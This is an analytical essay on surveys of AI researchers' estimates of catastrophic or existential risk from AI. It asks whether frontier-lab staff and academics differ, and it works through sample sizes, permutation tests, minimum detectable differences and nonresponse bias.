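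Her suggestion is less reassuring about the employer gap. If industry researchers are more likely than academics to recognize the team, and recognizing it makes worried researchers more likely to respond, industry's estimates would be inflated more than academia's. The two sectors could then look the same even though industry was less worried. Grace reports that different logos and affiliations produced similar response rates, so the effect is probably small, but each version could still have attracted people with different views.

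The funders have no obvious interest in whether one sector is more worried than the other, but agreement between the sectors does make the overall result more convincing. Grace and colleagues cite this agreement as part of their "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The equal medians support that claim, which only requires most people in each sector to give more than a negligible probability, but not the stronger claim that the sectors have the same views.

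### What other large surveys measured

Few other surveys are comparable. In the closest, from 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The two teams surveyed similar populations but got medians three points apart, which is another reason not to compare an industry figure from one survey with an academic figure from another.

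The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 is now mostly of historical interest. It asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents from a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Grace and colleagues cite only these totals. A breakdown by sector would show which group was more willing to call such a catastrophe plausible, but not necessarily which group thought it more likely, because people use "plausible" differently. A researcher who gives it a 1% chance might agree while one who gives it 5% disagrees. The question's threshold is also less severe than extinction.

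A 2023 Generation Lab survey asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about AI's future. About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. Similarly, 68% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But the Generation Lab surveyed only professors, so its results can't be used to compare academic and industry researchers.

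In the largest of these surveys, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Answers to such a question show which problems come to mind first, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still mention something more immediate. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If academics mentioned extinction more often than industry researchers did, they might think it more likely, or they might only have fewer everyday problems with AI to write about.

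The London survey's size doesn't make it more representative. AI Impacts reports that it had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, and notes that the London researchers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed responses. Grace is comparing another team's work with her own, but a lower response rate leaves more room for nonresponse bias. Because 96% of the people contacted didn't answer, a modest difference in who chose to reply could easily outweigh the benefit of over a thousand more respondents.

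## What have surveys of safety specialists and expert panels found?

AI safety specialists make up only a small part of broad surveys like AI Impacts', so those surveys provide little evidence about how specialists disagree. Several other teams have surveyed specialists directly or convened panels of AI experts. None appears to have published separate existential risk estimates for researchers at frontier labs, independent nonprofits and universities. But some have compared respondents by employer on related questions, and together the results show how much an average depends on who is asked.

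### The 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. Seventy-five responded, a rate of 56% compared with Bensinger's 38%. Many recipients worked at MIRI, FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy. Others worked at places Bensinger didn't contact, such as Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The team didn't send the survey to OpenAI or DeepMind, so the results don't cover frontier lab staff.

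The team mainly wanted to know how researchers expected an AI catastrophe to happen. They asked respondents to suppose that one had occurred and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. Respondents' estimates of the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

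Of the 75 respondents, 43 named an employer, and only one of those 43 worked at MIRI. The published results are abbreviated and don't include estimates by employer.

### Why were the 2021 estimates so much higher?

Bensinger's respondents gave a mean of 40% and a median of 30% on question 2. The two surveys' results differ by 17 points in the mean and 20 in the median, although the teams surveyed overlapping groups less than a year apart.

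Given its broader definition, the 2020 survey should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's, but its estimates were lower. In 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted any AI catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including wars and deliberate misuse. Bensinger's question 2 covered only AI systems that fail to do what the people deploying them want. The median respondent in the 2020 survey gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, so perhaps half of the risk for a typical respondent came from events that question 2 might exclude. A narrower question in 2020 would probably have lowered the estimates further and widened the gap.

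The higher share of MIRI staff among respondents in 2021 appears to explain only part of the gap between the 2020 and 2021 means. MIRI staff gave by far the highest estimates, and they were 19% of those who named an employer in 2021, compared with 2% in 2020. But removing their five answers lowers the 2021 mean only from 40% to 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap.

Some of the 17 people who didn't name an employer in 2021 may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding all 17 and the five known MIRI staff lowers the mean to 28%, not far above the 23% from 2020, but the median is still 26%, more than twice the 2020 figure. This adjustment removes too many people, since it drops all 17 regardless of where they worked, while the 2020 figures still include the 32 people who didn't name an employer.

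OpenAI's presence in 2021 can't explain the higher estimates either, because its six respondents had the lowest mean of any organization. Without them, the overall mean would have been 43%. Removing MIRI's respondents as well lowers it to about 37.5%, so the two changes mostly cancel out.

The participants may also have differed in subtler ways. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wanted people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. Bensinger guessed that the 2020 sample therefore included more people who had made a careful forecast but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity. His own 2021 survey was much shorter and may have attracted busier or less interested people. Neither difference would clearly have raised the 2021 estimates.

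The answer format is a more plausible explanation. Bensinger had respondents write in a probability, while the 2020 team had them choose from a list of 33 that started at 0.0001%. Fourteen options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers seem more normal. The middle option was 20%, so a respondent who felt moderately worried and chose a number near the middle would have given a much lower answer than someone who thinks of 50% as moderate. He doubted that listing the low numbers first mattered much.

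The phrasing could also have contributed. One of the organizers of the 2020 survey suggested that some respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition provided, and that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely. The organizer also thought that chance played a part, as did an effect Bensinger himself had raised. Bensinger's respondents may have known that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, or may have read the online argument that led to his survey.

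I think the wording and the answer list probably explain more than MIRI does, but we can't separate these effects because nobody gave both versions to the same people. A reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, many of them by individual researchers, ranked Bensinger's results around fourth from the top. The survey with the best data on employers therefore seems to have produced unusually high estimates overall. That doesn't necessarily distort the gaps between employers, but OpenAI's mean of 21% is about the same as the mean for all specialists in 2020.

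### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

A more recent survey of specialists took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that runs conferences and other programs about doing good effectively, holds this event for leaders in the field of existential risk. The organizers published results for the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

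These attendees gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

The question didn't specify AI as the cause. One respondent, who thought full extinction would be fairly hard, was thinking of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on the median estimate for AI alone, and some of the outcomes it covers may not be existential catastrophes.

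One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they belonged to an intellectual circle centered on effective altruism and a few shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He estimated that this circle represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said that the organizers had given attendees essays by prominent members of the circle and then presented the poll results as the views of the field's leaders.

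An organizer accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views. But he or she doubted that the essays attendees were given to read had much influence, because attendees' votes soon determined which were most prominent, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading any. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of steering the answers, but it doesn't address who was invited, which matters more for the average.

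Another critic listed five circles that he thought differed from the dominant one, including those around MIRI, academic machine learning and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The organizers published no results by employer, but they did compare people by when they expected AGI. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, although the correlation was weak. Even a breakdown by employer would have been hard to interpret, because a lab employee who attends a summit on existential security is probably more worried than most of their colleagues. If organizers choose worried people from every employer, the employers will look more alike than they are.

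### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the recipients had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. The fellowship participants made up most of the safety researchers in his sample.

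Field asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then read a short passage about AI and rate the statements again. Field did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so the table gives average ratings from before the reading for the four statements closest to a risk estimate.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
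| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were clearly the most worried on all four statements. Industry and academia differed by at most 0.3 points, and which of the two was more worried varied by statement. Industry respondents were more likely than academics to consider the risks overstated, but less likely to think that AGI was too distant to matter or that people could always turn AI systems off.

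The industry group was also very small. Its averages are all multiples of 1/14, and the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7, which suggests that only 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers rated these statements. Field's percentages imply that the 111 respondents included about 18 and 10. If one of the 14 industry respondents had strongly disagreed instead of strongly agreeing that the risks were overstated, the industry average would have been 3.29, almost the same as for academics.

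Field's respondents chose the category that best described their current work, so the categories only partly reflect employers. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind could have chosen "AI safety" instead of the industry category. The large gap between safety researchers and everyone else is therefore a difference by subject of work, and perhaps by familiarity with the arguments about AI risk, which Field also measured.

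### Expert panels with a few lab employees

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to including frontier lab employees. The institute has surveyed the same panel repeatedly since June 2025. At launch, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia.

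In the first three rounds, the institute compared each pair of expert groups on questions about the progress and effects of AI. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about 20 if the groups had identical views. The institute concluded that there were no systematic differences between the groups, and said this raises doubts about the popular idea that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than others.

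I don't think the result can settle that question. About three quarters of the industry group worked outside the five companies, so their answers could easily hide a difference between frontier lab staff and everyone else. The comparisons also didn't cover catastrophic risk.

In May and June 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They gave one estimate for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

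| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary compares experts with other groups on several questions but doesn't divide the experts by employer. The table still suggests one way an employer gap could arise. Suppose a lab employee and a professor both accept the 2% and 10% figures for 2100 and think these two scenarios are the only possible ones. If the lab employee puts the chance of rapid progress at 70% and the professor puts it at 20%, their overall estimates are 7.6% and 3.6%. The lab employee's estimate is about twice as high, even though they disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

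Another recent panel had even fewer lab staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, of whom 102 worked at universities and only nine at a frontier AI company. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments took no additional measures. Among the five risks ranked most severe, the highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

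That sounds far more alarming than LEAP's 1% for 2030, but the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower: over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The study also used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons and can then revise their answers. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it could also shrink any gap between employers, because lab employees and academics influence each other before the final round. The first-round answers would be better for comparing employers, though nine people from labs would still be a very small sample.

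### What lab staff think of safety practices

One survey has a sizable group from frontier labs, but it covers safety practices. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts in April and May 2023 and received 51 responses. Schuett had also worked on the 2020 survey. This time his team contacted people at labs, and it counted Microsoft and Meta as labs along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

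Respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, such as letting outsiders audit their models, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support was highest among the 25 lab respondents, who averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for 13 people from nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for 13 academics.

Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff differed significantly from both other groups, but this difference is less certain than it looks because their statistical test treated each rating as a separate observation. The test statistic counts pairs made up of one value from each group, and the reported figure is 325,295, although there are only 325 pairs of lab staff and academics. One enthusiastic respondent could contribute 50 high ratings, so 25 people provide much less independent evidence than their number of ratings suggests. The team found no significant difference between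 sectors on any individual practice and warned that its samples were small.

Lab staff also rated some individual proposals higher than other groups did and some lower. They gave 1.2 to labs scrutinizing each other, while academics gave 0.3 and nonprofit and think tank staff 0.2. But they gave only 0.5 to notifying a government before deploying a powerful system, compared with 1.5 from academics. They were also less supportive than other respondents of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 compared with 1.9).

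We can't convert these results into risk estimates. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may support outside audits as strongly as someone who puts it at 50%, since audits could also catch more ordinary problems. The team based some of the statements on practices labs already followed or had announced, so lab staff were partly rating their own employers' policies. The team also chose respondents for their expertise in safety and governance, so those from labs may have had little in common with the engineers who make up much of a lab's workforce.

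### Has anyone surveyed frontier lab staff about catastrophe?

There appears to be no published survey from 2024 to 2026 in which a broad sample of frontier lab staff estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. A small or little-known survey may exist, and the labs could have run others internally without releasing them.

The nearest substitute is a set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) held with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

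Field and colleagues did find academics more skeptical than lab researchers that AI systems would improve themselves and set off explosive growth. This fits the earlier example of the lab employee and the professor, where different expectations about speed made the lab employee look more worried. The finding doesn't show that lab staff give higher risk estimates, because they might also be more confident that they can make such systems safe.

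Other recent evidence either concerns a different question or comes from individuals. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This finding is about policy preferences, and people with very different estimates of the risk can support a slowdown.

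In September 2026, several lab employees publicly gave their views after Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, while many at OpenAI had not fully grasped them.

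If Marks and Coxon are right, an average for "frontier labs" would depend on which labs and seniority levels it covered. But these are three people's impressions, and two of the three work on safety. The Palisade interviews don't provide the missing evidence either, because according to SMARTmania, only one of the twelve people in the published videos had worked at Anthropic.

### How do employer gaps compare with gaps between surveys?

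These estimates often differ more between surveys than between employers. The table compares both kinds of gap in percentage points. It includes AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, for which SMARTmania gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10% from 1,489 answers.

| Higher estimates compared with lower | Gap in medians | Gap in means |
|---|---|---|
| **Between surveys** | | |
| Bensinger's 2021 respondents and the 2020 specialists | 20 | 17 |
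| 2026 Summit attendees and AI Impacts' 2024 respondents | 15 | 16 |
| **Between employers in one survey** | | |
| MIRI and everyone else who named an employer, 2021 | 44 | 52 |
| Others who named an employer, without MIRI, and OpenAI, 2021 | −1 | 10 |
| Industry and academia, AI Impacts 2023 | 0 | Not reported |

MIRI is the only employer where estimates differ from those at other employers by more than the surveys differ from each other. The 2020 and 2021 surveys differ by 17 points, even though both included people from MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. The gap in means between OpenAI and the remaining organizations is smaller, at 10 points.

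The OpenAI gap could still be real, since different wording could move all the answers in a survey by 20 points without changing a 10-point gap between groups.

Field's survey allows a fairer comparison because all his respondents rated the same statements. Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, more than five times the gap between industry and academia. The groups are small, but this suggests that a survey's average depends much more on how many safety specialists it includes than on its mix of industry and academic researchers.

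A team can produce an even larger gap by selecting people for their opinions, as Karger's did with its 22 opposed participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants were all specialists in the field and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. Because the organizers recruited both groups for their disagreement, the result doesn't show the typical gap between specialists and forecasters. Similarly, if a team recruits an employer's researchers for their views, their answers don't show what researchers there typically think.

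The median estimate was 10% among the specialists surveyed in 2020 and 30% among those in Bensinger's 2021 survey. If a frontier lab surveyed its staff now and published a median of 15%, that would be higher than the first figure and lower than the second. Neither comparison would show whether working at the lab had affected the staff's estimates.

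## How much can samples this small show?

Chance might explain why organizations' averages differ in the May 2021 survey, because OpenAI's average comes from six people and MIRI's from five. Differences in wording can't explain it, because everyone answered the same questions.

The survey has enough answers to show that MIRI's respondents were more worried than OpenAI's, but far too few to show whether OpenAI's respondents differed from those at universities. Missing answers are an even bigger problem, because if just one very worried person who left the employer field blank worked at OpenAI, counting them there could lift OpenAI's mean above the universities' mean.

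All the 2021 figures below are for question 2, about AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them want. The calculations are new and use data from Bensinger's spreadsheet.

### Could chance explain the gap between MIRI and OpenAI?

OpenAI's six answers were 2%, 10%, 22%, 30%, 30% and 30%. MIRI's five were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so every MIRI answer was higher than every OpenAI answer.

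A permutation test measures how likely this result would be if employers had nothing to do with the answers. In that case, any five of the eleven numbers would be equally likely to belong to MIRI, with the other six belonging to OpenAI. There are 462 ways to choose the five, and only one gives MIRI the five highest numbers, so the probability is 1 in 462, or about 0.2%. The usual two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, in which MIRI has the five lowest numbers, and this doubles the probability to about 0.4% (p ≈ 0.004). Researchers generally call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%.

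The test works well for tiny groups because it counts every possible way to split the answers between the two groups and doesn't assume that answers follow a bell curve. But it assumes that respondents formed their views independently, and colleagues often don't. If MIRI's five respondents had all adopted one shared estimate, they would count as one judgment alongside OpenAI's six, and that judgment would have a 1 in 7 chance of being the highest by luck. MIRI's answers varied too much for that, but 0.4% probably still overstates the strength of the evidence.

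MIRI and OpenAI also had the highest and lowest means of the five organizations that respondents named. Choosing the most extreme pair after seeing the results makes it more likely that a test will find a significant gap by chance. Five organizations make ten pairs, so a simple, cautious correction is to multiply the probability by ten. The result is about 4%, which is only just significant.

A comparison between MIRI and everyone else who named an employer is more convincing. All five MIRI respondents gave higher answers than any of the other 22. There are 80,730 ways to pick five answers out of 27, so if answers were unrelated to employer, the probability of a separation this complete in either direction would be about 1 in 40,000. Any of the five organizations could have stood out like this, and multiplying by five to account for that raises the probability to about 1 in 8,000.

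Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between these respondents. The test doesn't show what caused the gap, and its result doesn't extend to the 12 people at MIRI who received the survey but either didn't answer or didn't name their employer.

Some of the other groups are too small for any answers to show a statistically significant difference. For example, two respondents were from CHAI or Berkeley and six were from OpenAI, and there are only 28 ways to divide eight people into groups of those sizes. Even if both respondents from CHAI or Berkeley had answered 100%, the two-sided p-value would have been 2 in 28, or 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

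### Could the survey detect a gap between OpenAI and the universities?

The 12 university respondents gave a mean estimate of 29%, compared with 21% for OpenAI respondents, though OpenAI had the higher median. This 8-point gap in means is much smaller than the 59-point gap between MIRI and OpenAI.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a sample of a given size would reveal as significant 80% of the time. For a gap in means, it is approximately:

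Minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from their group's mean. Multiplying the SD by the square root gives the standard error, or how much the gap would typically vary if we repeated the survey with different people. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which both come from the bell curve. An observed gap has to be about 1.96 standard errors wide to be significant, and the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors wider than that for the observed gap to be significant 80% of the time.

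The university answers varied more than OpenAI's, with an SD of 21 points compared with 12. The pooled SD is 18.7 points. The square root of 1/6 + 1/12 is 0.5, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 18.7 × 0.5, or about 26 points. The observed gap was less than a third of that.

The formula gives a slightly low figure for groups this small, and a more exact version gives about 28 points. Answers varied less within MIRI and within OpenAI, so the approximate formula gives 23 points for that pair, which is why eleven people were enough to reveal a gap of 59 points.

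A gap that isn't statistically significant could still be real. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true gaps that would fit the data reasonably well, runs from OpenAI's mean being 28 points lower than the universities' to 12 points higher. This range includes zero, but also gaps large enough to matter a great deal to anyone deciding how far to trust a lab's view of the risk. It is therefore a mistake to cite this survey as evidence that lab and university researchers agree, or that they disagree.

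Comparing every OpenAI respondent with every university respondent also shows the overlap. The OpenAI respondent gave the higher answer in about 41% of these pairs, counting ties as half.

If the true gap were 8 points, a survey of this size, with six lab employees and 12 academics, would find a significant difference only about 13% of the time. When answers vary this much, the observed gap has to reach about 20 points to be significant, so a significant result would exaggerate the true gap. If several teams ran such surveys and published only significant results, the published gaps would all be at least twice as large as the real one.

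### How many people would it take?

By the same formula, a survey would need about 86 people in each group, or 172 in total, to detect an 8-point gap 80% of the time. Bensinger sent his survey to only about 117 people across all the organizations. Even if all 85 members of the OpenAI chat channel had qualified and replied, the lab group would have been one person short of 86.

The required sample size also depends on how much respondents disagree. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, answers to the main extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 points. If answers varied that much within both lab staff and academics, detecting an 8-point difference between the groups would take about 130 people in each.

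These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample from a much larger population, such as everyone who might do safety research at a lab or university. If we only want to know what Bensinger's 117 or so recipients thought, the uncertainty is smaller, because the 27 people who named an employer were about 23% of that group. If that share was similar at OpenAI and the universities, the standard correction lowers the minimum detectable difference from 26 points to about 23, which is still nearly three times the observed gap.

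The table applies the formula to other comparisons. The last five rows use AI Impacts' SD of 23 points. That figure is an assumption for the two expert panels, because neither was asked AI Impacts' question.

| Comparison | People in each group | Minimum detectable difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and OpenAI, 2021 | 5 and 6 | 23 points |
| OpenAI and universities, 2021 | 6 and 12 | 26 points |
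| Frontier AI companies and universities, Saeri and colleagues | 9 and 102 | 22 points |
| Five large AI and chip companies and computer scientists, LEAP panel | 20 and 76 | 16 points |
| Industry and academia, AI Impacts 2023, if half were from industry | about 660 each | 3.5 points |
| The same, if a fifth were from industry | 264 and 1,057 | 4.4 points |
| The same, if a tenth were from industry | 132 and 1,189 | 5.9 points |

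The size of the smaller group largely determines how small a difference between groups a survey can detect. Saeri and colleagues had 102 university experts but only nine from frontier AI companies. Recruiting more academics is much easier than recruiting more lab staff, but it would barely help, because even with a million university experts the minimum detectable difference would be about 21 points.

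AI Impacts' 2023 survey was large enough to detect quite small differences between industry and academia. With 1,321 people answering the main extinction question, it could detect a gap of 3.5 points if half of them worked in industry, or about 6 points if only a tenth did. The number from each sector isn't published. The 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had 1,580 respondents, compared with 2,778 in 2023, so it might not detect gaps quite this small.

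Comparing industry with academia doesn't help much with frontier labs. In the hypothetical survey described earlier, a ten-point gap between frontier labs and everyone else appeared as only a one-point gap between industry and academia. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 8,300 people in each sector, more than 12 times as many answers as the extinction question received. A survey that recorded which respondents worked at frontier labs could detect the full ten-point gap with about 83 lab employees and 83 other researchers.

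### What if the undisclosed answers came from OpenAI?

The calculations so far leave out the 17 people with undisclosed affiliations, 16 of whom gave single numbers. We don't know how many worked at OpenAI, so the table shows how OpenAI's average would change if five of them did.

| Undisclosed answers added to OpenAI's six | OpenAI mean | OpenAI median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 26% |
| The five lowest (3% to 20%) | 16% | 18% |
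| Five chosen at random | 32% on average | Varies |
| The five highest (70% to 95%) | 50% | 30% |

The mean could rise by 29 points but fall by only about 4, because OpenAI's known answers were already low. Assuming a different number of hidden OpenAI respondents hardly widens the range. The mean would stay between about 16% and 51% however many of the 16 worked there.

One undisclosed answer could reverse the order of OpenAI and the universities. Four of the 16 undisclosed answers were 80% or higher. If one of those four people worked at OpenAI, its mean would be at least 29.1%, slightly above the universities' 28.8%. Some of the 16 may have worked at FHI or CHAI instead. If each group gained five typical undisclosed answers, OpenAI's mean would be about 32% and the universities' about 33%, so the gap would shrink from 8 points to 2.

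The median looks much more stable in the table, but this depends on stopping at five added answers. With those five very high answers included, the median is still 30%, the answer three OpenAI respondents gave. Also adding the sixth-highest undisclosed answer, 60%, would raise the median to 45%.

Even the gap between MIRI and OpenAI could reverse in the worst case. If the five lowest answers from respondents with undisclosed employers came from MIRI and the five highest from OpenAI, MIRI's mean would be 46% and OpenAI's 50%. This is hard to believe, because MIRI's undisclosed respondents would have to be among the least worried people in the survey while its known respondents were among the most worried. Reversing the order of OpenAI and the universities is much more plausible, because it would take only one worried person at OpenAI.

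These ranges show what is possible but not how likely each case is. People's reasons for leaving the field blank may make some cases more likely than others, as a later section discusses.

### How nonresponse bias affects an employer gap

At least the people with undisclosed affiliations gave their estimates. About 62% of the people who received Bensinger's survey gave no answer, and nobody knows what they would have said. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Its effect on a mean is:

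Error = share who didn't answer × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

Bensinger's respondents gave a mean estimate of 40%. If the 62% of recipients who didn't answer would have averaged 20%, the survey overstated the recipients' mean by 0.62 × 20, or about 12 points. With no assumptions about their views, the recipients' mean could be anywhere from 15% (if they all would have said 0%) to 78% (if they all would have said 100%).

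The number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but the bias remains if the same kinds of people don't respond, so a survey with thousands of respondents can still mislead.

An employer gap is more robust than an overall average because errors that affect both groups equally cancel out, but unequal errors can still bias it. Only about a tenth of the industry researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Suppose those who didn't respond were 5 points less worried than those who did, while academics who responded had the same views as those who didn't. The industry mean would then be about 4.5 points too high. That is more than the 3.5 points the survey could detect with an even split between sectors, so it could easily show a significant gap even if both sectors had the same views.

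A group that people choose to join can give very different estimates from the wider field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which adapted AI Impacts' extinction question. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Self-selection probably explains some of this 34-point difference, but the audience also came from a different population, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The organizers also added a note about AI being "unimpeded" to the question.

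### How the two surveys checked for nonresponse bias

Bensinger could do little to check for nonresponse bias, and in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* he warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered. Because he worked at MIRI, he did check whether his colleagues had been especially willing to reply. They were 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. One fewer reply from MIRI would have made the two shares almost the same, so the difference is no sign of a problem. But the check doesn't show whether the five MIRI respondents were more worried than their colleagues who didn't reply.

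AI Impacts checked much more thoroughly. In an appendix to their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents by gender, region, citations, PhD start year and whether they worked in industry. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, they found that women were 66% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The figure was 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

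The team then checked whether these characteristics were related to people's views. Women gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but only about one in ten of those contacted were women, so a shortage of them couldn't have changed the overall results much. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that having too few such respondents would make the survey understate the risk, whereas critics usually suspect that the survey overstates it. Highly cited researchers are generally more senior, and Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome.

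Few people skipped questions, which fits the low dropout rate described earlier. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question, which was about automating AI research. Respondents had to answer the question about AI's long-run outcomes to continue the survey.

Finally, the team considered whether the survey had mainly attracted people with a strong interest in the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when AI would outperform humans at every task. More interested respondents do seem to worry more. Those who had thought more about the social impacts of such AI gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. The strength of this link is unclear, because Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the people who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome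 above 10%, but also give that group's median as 5%. These figures can't both be right, since the median must be above 10% if 71% answered above 10%.

In the published version, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. That seems generous, since three of the groups they checked responded at about two thirds of the average rate or less. These differences matter little for the headline median of 5%, which is hard to bias, but they matter more for comparing employers, because industry researchers were the least likely to respond.

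Checks like these can't rule out nonresponse bias. Researchers with the same gender, region, citation count and type of employer can hold opposite views on AI risk, and those views may affect whether they answer the survey.

### Asking the people who didn't answer

The most direct way to learn what nonrespondents think is to contact some of them again. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016) describes one such attempt after a survey in 2012 and 2013. They worried that people who considered human-level AI unlikely, or thought the idea was confused, had ignored the survey. One conference speaker, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

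Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 28 nonrespondents and urged them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help measure bias. Three answered, and all of them expected human-level AI sooner than the mean for their group, the opposite of what the researchers had feared. But three people are too few to support a conclusion, and someone as hostile to the survey as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too.

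In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands invited. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, including a worry that such surveys draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of existing problems. If many people with that view stayed away, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are, but 12 volunteers can't show how common that view is.

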